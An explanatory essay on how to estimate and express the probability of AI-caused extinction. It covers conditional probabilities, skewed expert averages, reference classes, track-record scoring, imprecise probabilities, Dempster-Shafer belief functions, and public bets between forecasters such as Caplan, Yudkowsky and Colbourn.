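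For example, suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The candidate's chance of passing the first stage is 50%. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and the chance approaches 90% at later stages. The chance of passing all six is 27%, whereas someone who used 50% for every stage would calculate 1.6%.

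Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them is correct as long as he really pictured the earlier steps having happened. For the fifth premise, that meant imagining a world in which AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. AI is probably harder to control there than he now expects, which should raise the probability, but the damage would also have frightened governments, which should lower it. Overlooking connections between steps can therefore make an estimate too high or too low, although in Silver's case the direction was clear.

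### When a few high guesses make the average

Forecasters are also unsure about each step, so a few combinations of high values can account for much of the overall probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the right probability for each of six steps is equally likely to be 90% or 30%, independently of the others. Her average for each step is 60%, so her overall probability is 5%, as before. This 5% is an average over 64 combinations of high and low values. The median risk, with three steps high and three low, is only 2%. The seven combinations with at least five high steps are 11% of the cases but contribute more than half of the average.

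She can say that the risk of catastrophe is 5% and also that it is probably 2% or less. If she believes her own guesses, 5% is the chance she gives to catastrophe, so the lower figure doesn't show that estimates like Carlsmith's exaggerate the danger, as some people conclude. But her 5% depends mostly on the worst combinations, so research that ruled those out would lower it a lot. If the steps' probabilities tend to be high or low together, the extremes matter even more.

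The same thing happens when researchers average over people. At the start of the adversarial collaboration, the 11 sceptics' mean forecast was 0.54%, more than five times their median. The highest forecast, 3%, accounts for half of that mean.

Asking more experts may not fix this. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that extreme errors seem to be very common. His simulations show that averages of such data may never converge, however many forecasts are added. An average of probabilities must converge eventually, because no probability can exceed 100%. But when most people say one in a thousand or less and a few say 30%, the average depends almost entirely on how many of the high estimates happen to be in the sample.

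### What could justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or a good track record, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

Induction needs a reference class of similar past events. Forecasters can often find one even for events that look unique. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but Philip Tetlock pointed out that leaving could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps estimate how likely someone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

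They concede that this is a difference of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Forecasters may therefore learn something from imperfect comparisons, but they still have to decide which to use, and in the adversarial collaboration the two groups chose different ones. The comparison with other species is weaker than it first appears. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees never controlled what happened to mice, despite being much more intelligent, and that they did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI they build. The sceptics' observation that the world changes slowly is also weak evidence, since it would have been a reason not to expect the industrial revolution. Such loose comparisons can give someone a reason to worry or to relax, but they can hardly show that 3% is a better estimate than 0.3%.

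Plenty of data doesn't guarantee a good answer either. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and its rarity. Extending that relationship to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the relationship has to hold for another seven. Its exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer more than ten-billion-fold.

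Researchers can deduce the risk from asteroids. Astronomers can work out how often large ones hit from records of thousands of small impacts, and physicists can calculate how much dust would ruin agriculture around the world. But no theory connects the design of an AI to the probability that people will lose control of it. The nearest attempts compare computers with brains, and they are about when AI might become capable, not what it would do.

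The remaining source of these probabilities is forecasters' judgement. The tournament's organisers published the participants' reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor found speculation in them but no quantitative models of how things might go wrong. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. A forecaster who can't explain her reasoning is sometimes trusted because she has been right before, but that trust may not extend to a very different kind of question. People would not believe someone who announced that aliens would land next year, even if she had called every recent election correctly. In the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction.

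### How long a record would it take?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record may not reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%, and assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

The two differ only on the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%, and even there by no more than a percentage point. If ε is the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give, her average score per question is worse by about

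log score: ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

Luck has a much larger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of a single score to be about 0.1, so luck typically moves an average over *N* forecasts by √(0.1/*N*). For this to shrink to the size of the difference *d*, the forecasters need

*N* = 0.1/*d*²

This gives 160 million forecasts with the log score and 900 billion with the Brier score. Being 95% sure which forecaster was better would take several times as many.

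Much of this depends on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. One of them may then do worse only because more surprising things happened on her questions. In a tournament, everyone usually answers the same questions. The perfect and the cautious forecaster would then get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. The table shows the same method's results for that case.

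| Questions | Forecasts needed, log score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster | 160 million | 900 billion |
| The same for both | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| The same for both, all with true probabilities below 1% | 400 | 300 |

The last row is so low because anyone could detect the cautious forecaster's overestimates by counting how many events happened. If 1,000 events have an average probability of 0.5%, about five will happen, but she will have predicted ten.

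Narayanan and Kapoor call such exaggeration "empirically undetectable", which is true of an ordinary record on mixed questions but not of every record. An insurer with data on thousands of factories would soon notice if an adviser always overestimated the risk of fire. To test forecasts of extinction from AI in this way, forecasters would need hundreds of independent, rare events that resemble it and have outcomes they can check within a few years. Nobody has such a list, so the obstacle is again the lack of a reference class. Smaller probabilities would require a much longer list, since an estimate of one in 100,000 would look too high only after about 300,000 such events, none of which happened.

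### Biased in which direction?

If we can't use a track record to correct forecasters' errors, it matters a great deal who the forecasters are. Narayanan and Kapoor think selection bias raises the estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful has reason to fear it. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction, so people with that worry may be more likely to take up forecasting.

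Modesty can have the same effect. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. Like the cautious forecaster in the calculation, he avoids very low probabilities, but his minimum is even higher.

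Other biases lower the estimates. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that might frighten them. The tournament's participants, especially the superforecasters, badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. That error is evidence against the idea that forecasters always exaggerate about AI, though it doesn't show that they also underestimated the chance of extinction.

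Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these reasons less persuasive, and set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers first. Whatever its political merits, this principle can't establish whether the numbers are too high or too low. A reader who thinks the experts' 3% is biased has a reason to trust it less, but would need to know the size of each bias before replacing it with a lower figure.

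### Scoring forecasters against each other

Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers can reward careful work on a question that nobody can settle in time. The tournament did this for its long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good forecasting records into separate teams and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median.

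Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may all settle on a lazy answer. Suppose three people have to say how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always builds a serious model, and expects anyone who does so to arrive at 500 million, the others have to build one too if they want to win.

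Karger and colleagues tested the idea in June 2021 with 1,284 people and ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that winners would be drawn at random. The median error score (lower is better) was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. On another measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, the first group did slightly better than the second, at −0.61 against −0.51. These two groups spent about the same amount of time on the task.

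So people can work just as hard, and do about as well, when their reward doesn't depend on the outcome. But this evidence doesn't extend to forecasts of extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that these participants were predicting an expert panel rather than each other, so the experiment tested a slightly different method. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. Nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments didn't adopt, so that study could show only how the method works in practice.

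On the ten questions, people who made more effort could get closer to the truth by looking up weather forecasts and recent case numbers. If there is little evidence to find about extinction from AI, someone who wants to match the other team may do best by guessing what people like them usually say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method could be used for more than probabilities, such as judging which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce the risk most. They acknowledge that the gains in knowledge may be modest and may not extend more than five years ahead.

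Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If all the other forecasters overestimate a risk by a factor of ten, a forecaster with a more accurate estimate will lose money by reporting it. If AI experts had to predict only other AI experts' answers, and superforecasters only other superforecasters', the experts who said 3% and the superforecasters who said 0.38% could all collect the full prize.

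## Should deep uncertainty be expressed as a single probability?

A weather forecaster who gives a 3% chance of rain can draw on thousands of similar days, but the experts and superforecasters had no comparable record for their estimates of 3% and 0.38%. Some philosophers and risk analysts think people who know so little should not give a single probability. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, think a single number is the best way to state even a poorly founded opinion.

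### Choices and prices

Suppose a shopkeeper can insure $100,000 of stock against flooding for $500 a year and cares only about her average loss. If she declines, she is acting as if the chance of a flood is below 0.5% a year. She has made a judgement about that chance even if she says she has no idea what it is. Bayesians argue that people can't avoid such judgements, so they should state them where others can check them.

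The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the 1920s and 1930s using bets. They treated a person's credence in an event as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. If her prices break the rules of probability, someone can offer her a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose her money whatever happens.

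For example, a football fan values a ticket on Brazil winning the World Cup at 40 cents and one on Argentina at 30 cents, but a ticket that pays if either team wins at only 60 cents. A bookmaker sells her the first two tickets and buys the third from her.

| Winner | She pays for two tickets | She receives for one | She collects | She pays out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $0.70 | $0.60 | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
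| Argentina | $0.70 | $0.60 | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Another team | $0.70 | $0.60 | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

She accepted each bet at her own price and still lost ten cents. To rule out a guaranteed loss, she has to value the combined ticket at 70 cents, as probability theory requires. John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If her prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss.

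The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses several objections, including that the fan could refuse to bet or might never meet a clever bookmaker. A bookmaker who took the other side of all three bets would guarantee her a ten-cent profit. The threat of losing money is therefore a weak reason to follow the rules. A better reason is that, by breaking them, she has put two different prices on the same thing, since the two single tickets together pay the same as the combined ticket.

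This argument does not determine which probability to give. Someone who gives 0.1% for extinction and 99.9% for survival is as consistent as someone who gives 25% and 75%. The argument also assumes that people would buy and sell at the same price. Someone might pay at most 5 cents for a ticket but refuse to sell one for less than 30 cents. No bookmaker could guarantee a profit from her, because if the true probability were 10%, every bet she accepted would be in her favour. So the Dutch book is a good reason to keep one's probabilities consistent, but not to have only one probability for each event.

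### What words hide

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs whether a force of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro. They agreed among themselves that the chance was about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

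In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how much information such vagueness loses. They used 888,328 forecasts about world politics, made by 1,832 volunteers between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. A phrase like "a fair chance" can't be scored, so they rounded each numerical forecast to the middle of a category. With two categories, "likely" and "unlikely", a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. The table shows how much this rounding worsened the average Brier score.

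| Number of equal categories | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 2% | 40% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original errors were small. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises it to 0.0625, about 156 times worse. On the typical question, rounding to two categories made the superforecasters' score 142% worse.

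By a cautious test, the average superforecaster could use about 11 categories of probability. People with an hour's training in probability could use slightly more categories than those without it, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. This is good evidence against the common excuse that world politics is too complicated for numbers.

The study by Friedman and colleagues is much weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction. Its volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and every question had an answer that the researchers could check. Nobody can measure how much rounding reduces the accuracy of an extinction forecast.

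Most extinction forecasts would also fall into the lowest of the seven categories, which runs from 0 to 14%. In that range, rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores but slightly improved the typical score for all forecasters, by 0.5% on the Brier score and 7.5% on the log score. Evidently, many people's very low forecasts had been too low. Extinction forecasts may also be too low, or they may be too high.

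Even so, seven categories would be too few for discussing extinction. They would turn both 3% and 0.38% into 7%, so the two groups would seem to agree. People need the numbers to see the disagreement, even if they can't tell which group is right.

### Scott Alexander's three coins

Scott Alexander makes a more general case for assigning probabilities to unique events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He points out that people already describe in words how likely such events are. They can call it "very unlikely" that humans will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the second would require overturning known physics. Percentages let people state such differences without inventing dozens of phrases.

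Critics object that giving a number implies knowledge the forecaster doesn't have. Alexander replies with three cases: a coin you know is fair, a coin you suspect is biased, though you don't know towards which side, and a process you know only to have two outcomes, one of them arbitrarily labelled "heads". The probability of heads is 50% in each case, because it describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, not how much you know about them. Readers can ask the forecaster separately how much evidence supports the number.

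Alexander also describes Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using their number than by picking another. If someone insists that 17% isn't really a probability, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it in exactly the same way.

This is a good answer to people who reject all probabilities for unique events, but it depends on the team's record. Nobody has a comparable record on extinction, so a government has much less reason to rely on Samotsvety's estimate of that risk. Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

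He goes further and says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%. He thinks people object because they do know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But the answer under complete ignorance depends on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who splits the probability equally between extinction and survival gives extinction 50%, while someone who splits it equally among extinction, the collapse of civilisation and neither gives extinction a third.

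The coins also show how a Bayesian can express ignorance. Suppose each coin in the first two cases lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who is certain that the first coin is fair still gives a 50% probability of heads on the next toss. If she initially thought every possible bias of the second coin was equally likely, Laplace's rule now gives 11/12, or 92%. She began with the same probability for both coins, but the ten heads changed only her estimate for the second. A forecaster can therefore show how little she knows by saying how much various findings would change her estimate.

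### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between chance and ignorance in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of its bottles will burst, so it can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. An insurer can do the same with fires by covering many buildings. A business that launches an unfamiliar product has no similar cases to count. Human extinction caused by AI is an extreme example of what Knight called uncertainty.

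In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight imagines an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls for every black one, and another knows only that there are some of each colour. Knight concedes that if the second man had to bet, he would have to act as if the two colours were equally likely, which is what a Bayesian would advise.

Many people don't act as if they assign a single probability to each uncertain event, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Given a choice between betting on red and betting on blue, many people bet on red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow", many of the same people choose "blue or yellow", because they know that 60 of the 90 marbles would win. The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only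 if the reverse is true, so no single probability for blue can justify both.

A Bayesian can call this a mistake. It may also come from a sensible suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, an explanation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) attributes to the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. But some philosophers think that people are right to treat known and unknown chances differently, and that describing their beliefs takes more than a single probability.

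### A committee of probabilities

One such description is a set of probabilities, which works like a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that fits the evidence. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for blue range from 0 to 2/3. Someone unsure about AI might have a committee whose estimates of extinction risk range from 0.1% to 25%.

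A range of probabilities shows how little the evidence settles, but it makes decisions harder. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost only if the risk is above 1%, and a person's range includes probabilities on both sides of 1%. The person is undecided, which is different from thinking that the two options are equally good. If they were equally good, adding a dollar to one of them would decide it. Here a dollar won't help, because the precaution would still be better at some probabilities in the range and worse at others.

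She can adopt a tie-breaking rule, such as always listening to the most worried member. For this decision, she then acts as someone with a single probability of 25% would. Strat (1990) points out in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that when there is too little information, no theory can determine what people should do without an added assumption. Seamus Bradley, a philosopher who defends sets of probabilities, applied them to climate policy and concluded that such decisions are inevitably difficult.

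The philosopher Adam Elga thinks indecision can also be irrational. Suppose someone offers a woman two bets, one after the other. The first wins $15 if it doesn't rain tomorrow and loses $10 if it does, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability of rain would accept at least one, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But if the woman has a range of probabilities from 10% to 80%, neither bet is favourable across the whole range, so she may refuse both and miss out on the guaranteed $5.

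In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replies that Elga has not proved his case. For example, the woman could decide in advance to take both bets. Her second decision would then depend on her plan as well as her beliefs about the rain.

Ranges can also get wider when people learn something. In a well-known puzzle, a court has found one of three prisoners guilty, and each has a 1/3 chance of being the one. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer had a choice of two names. Let *q* be the chance that he would then name the second. The first prisoner's chance of being guilty is now

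(*q*/3) / (*q*/3 + 1/3) = *q*/(1 + *q*)

If the prisoner assumes that the jailer chose at random, *q* is 1/2 and his probability is still 1/3. If he knows nothing about *q*, his probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The range would have been the same if the jailer had named the third prisoner, so the prisoner knew in advance that his exact 1/3 would become a range whatever the jailer said.

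Some probability ranges never change, whatever the evidence. Vallinder examines how this can happen in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If a range represents the opinions of a committee whose members have every degree of stubbornness, some members will stay close to 0% and others close to 100% after any amount of evidence. Leaving out the most stubborn members avoids this, but deciding which opinions are too stubborn is again a personal judgement.

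### Belief and Plausibility

In May 2026 Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed asking AI experts for more than a probability. His method uses a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He explains it with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. There are three reasonable answers to the question of how strongly to expect a star:

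- *Belief* measures the evidence for a star. Only one face certainly has one, so it is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two faces certainly have no star, so it is 4/6.
- *Probability* requires a guess about the unknown faces. One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so Lohn suggests 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of the die you know nothing about. If you had seen all six faces, all three numbers would be the same.

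The evidence about the die can be written as three shares that add up to 1: for a star (1/6), against (2/6) and unknown (3/6). Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two. He then applies this to the sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration, who began with medians of about 0.1% and 25%. They could have had exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

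| Group | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, both groups see equally little evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and disagree only about how much evidence there is that it won't. They should therefore debate the reasons for expecting safety rather than the dangers.

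Lohn chose these numbers to show what is possible, and he doubts that they describe the real groups. The concerned participants cited the fate of less intelligent species, presumably as evidence for catastrophe, while the sceptics' observation that the world changes slowly counts as evidence against it. The groups' actual Beliefs were therefore probably different. To find out, someone would have had to ask them a second question.

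His formula also assumes that the unknown part would divide in the same proportions as the known part. When most of the evidence is missing, this assumption affects the result far more than the evidence does. For the die, it gives each unseen face a 1/3 chance of having a star. If each has an even chance instead, the probability of rolling a star is 5/12, or 42%. Applying the same even split to the table would raise the sceptics' probability from 0.1% to 25%, and that of the concerned group from 25% to 50%.

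### Combining two experts

Lohn also shows how to combine the views of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The result depends heavily on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%.

Suppose they count it all as evidence against catastrophe. Multiplying their shares gives

both for: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

in conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

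The two best-known rules treat the conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Nothing is unknown, so Plausibility is also 4.2%. The computer scientist Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

If the experts meant that they didn't know about the rest, there is no conflict. Evidence for catastrophe is absent only if both experts' evidence fails, so Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. In a third version, the rest is evidence against catastrophe, but an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as unknown. The appendix to Lohn's report contains some misprints, such as 0.003 instead of 0.03, but recalculating all three versions confirms his results.

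| The remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. This supports Lohn's view that one number per expert is not enough, but it also means that the analyst's choice of method can greatly change the result. Neither rule suits experts who have read the same papers, because both treat each opinion as new evidence. For that case Lohn suggests a kind of averaging, which gives the two unreliable experts a combined Belief of 5.2%.

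He acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, which makes the tumour certain. Yager's rule assigns the tumour a Belief of only 0.01% and treats the rest as unknown.

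Lohn expects that stating ignorance openly will make risk assessments more accurate over time by pushing people to reduce that ignorance. He leaves open whether experts' Beliefs would be more or less accurate than their probabilities. Analysts have had far more practice with probabilities, but it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether a catastrophe will happen. He writes that policymakers should be just as sceptical of experts' statements about the strength of evidence as of their probabilities. His main recommendation is that people keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against.

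### Pearl's sandwich

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, warned against basing decisions on Belief. He interprets it as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which can be much lower than the probability that the claim is true. For example, an engineer repairing a circuit usually wants to know whether a part is faulty, and it may be faulty even if she can't prove it.

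Pearl illustrates the danger with an example. Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter chooses his guess by tossing a coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning whichever sandwich it is, so learning which it is would not change his chance. But his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither result of the coin toss proves that he will. If he learns that the sandwich is ham, one of the two results would prove that he will win, so his Belief rises to 50%. Learning that it is turkey would also raise his Belief to 50%.

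If Paul valued his chance of winning by his Belief, he would pay up to $500 for useless information. Someone could repeatedly take his money by selling it to him, much as the bookmaker took advantage of the football fan. Under Dempster's rule, the prisoner's Belief that he is guilty likewise rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer called Pearl's review of the theory's problems thorough. Pearl also thought the theory was useful as a rich language for describing evidence, close to the way people naturally talk about it, as long as they turn the result into ordinary probabilities before they act. Lohn's two extra questions meet that condition, but a government that chose its policy by comparing Beliefs would violate it.

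### What a listener can learn

Suppose a minister asks an adviser about some danger from AI. The adviser could answer in four ways.

| Answer | What the minister learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | The adviser thinks it probably won't happen | Whether she means 30% or one in a million |
| "5%" | How much weight to give the danger in a decision | How much evidence she has |
| "Between 0.1% and 25%" | How widely reasonable estimates differ | Which estimate to act on |
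| "Belief 1%, Plausibility 80%" | There is little evidence either way | How likely it is |

The second answer is the most useful if the minister has to decide today, because she can't act on the third or fourth without settling on a number or adopting a rule that serves the same purpose. Alexander and Lohn both think a listener should be able to find out what evidence a probability is based on. They disagree mainly about whether the speaker should volunteer it.

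If a minister can wait before deciding, the most useful thing to add to an estimate of 5% may be how much it could change. Suppose one adviser says 5% and expects to stay between 4% and 6% whatever researchers find next year. Another also says 5%, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the research will raise her estimate to 21%, and that otherwise it will fall to 1%. Both would give the same advice if the minister had to decide today, but only the second has a strong reason to recommend paying for the research.

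## What do bets reveal that stated probabilities do not?

An adviser who tells a minister that a danger has a 5% chance of occurring usually loses nothing if the number is badly wrong. People who distrust such numbers often ask for a bet. A bet makes being wrong cost money, requires both sides to agree on exactly what would count as being right, and leaves a record that is harder to reinterpret than a remark in an interview.

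The odds of a bet imply a probability. Someone who risks losing *a* dollars to win *b* breaks even if her chance of winning is

*a*/(*a* + *b*)

A woman who risks $10 to win $40 breaks even on average if her chance of winning is 20%. If she cares only about the money, she should accept the bet when she thinks her chance is higher than that, and her opponent should accept when he thinks it is lower. Her acceptance doesn't reveal whether she thinks her chance is 21% or 90%.

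### The optimist pays first

People can bet on extinction if the optimist pays first, since nobody who predicted it correctly could collect afterwards. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan published, he wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

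If he wins, Caplan doubles his money in 13 years, a real return of about 5.5% a year (2^(1/13) − 1). He described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that rate.

For Yudkowsky, it is a loan that he has to repay only if humanity survives. Suppose the ordinary real interest rate is 2%. A certain payment of $200 in 13 years is then worth 200/1.02^13, or about $155, today. If *p* is the chance of extinction, the loan costs him (1 − *p*) × $155 on average, so he gains only if

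*p* > 1 − 100/155 ≈ 35%

Caplan can expect to gain if he puts the chance of extinction below 35% and trusts Yudkowsky to pay. A 35% risk spread evenly over the 13 years is about 3.3% a year, roughly the gap between the 5.5% return and the 2% interest rate.

Yudkowsky warned against inferring from the bet that he put the chance above 35%. In a comment under the announcement, he explained that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He had jokingly proposed using Caplan's talent for winning bets to save the world.

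### Greg Colbourn's loans

At least three people have since made similar bets with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Vasco Grilo describes the largest in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, and Ben Chugg describes another in *January 2025 updates* (2025). Caplan made the third and reports it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). The last column applies the same 2% interest rate to all four bets.

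| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid if humanity survives | Years | Real return per year | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% |
| Chugg and Colbourn, 2024 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 5.1 | 15% | 45% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 | Over 19% | 46% |

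The first repayment is due in January 2028, so all four bets are still open.

Colbourn's terms are much worse for the pessimist than Yudkowsky's, because Colbourn has to repay double so soon. In the discussion of Grilo's bet, he put the chance of humanity surviving the next five years at about 50%. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of humanity not surviving 3.7 years is about 40%, which is less than the 46% he needs. He accepted mainly to show that he took the danger seriously, and he also thought that €10,000 would do PauseAI more than twice as much good now as in 2028. Several commenters complained that using bets for publicity makes it harder to tell from them what people believe.

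A lender also has to worry about default. Grilo expected shares to grow by about 20% over the period, so he needed at least a 60% chance of getting his €20,000. He put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, so for him the bet depended almost entirely on whether Colbourn would pay. He could have asked for security, but setting aside €20,000 as a guarantee would have left Colbourn with €10,000 less to spend before the end of the world than if he had never bet.

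The pessimist gains only if he uses the money before the catastrophe he expects. Someone who expects to die in 2028 with savings in the bank gains nothing by adding another €10,000 to them. He should also take any cheaper loan first, and most people with a steady income can borrow at well under 20%. Colbourn said he could not get a bank loan and was paying about 10% on loans backed by cryptocurrency.

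Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone almost certain of doom within a few years, but a weak one to someone who puts the risk at 10% over 13 years. When the ordinary rate is 2%, she should pay at most 2.8% a year for a loan, and ordinary lenders are unlikely to offer her that.

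The sums are also small. Yudkowsky's $100 comes to less than $8 a year, and a stake one person would barely notice might be a month's rent for another. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the public debate, the bet would be just a loan.

### Olympiads, exams and journals

Most bets about AI concern milestones that both sides expect to live to see. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, about his disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked only their reputations. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano later agreed that the answer was yes.

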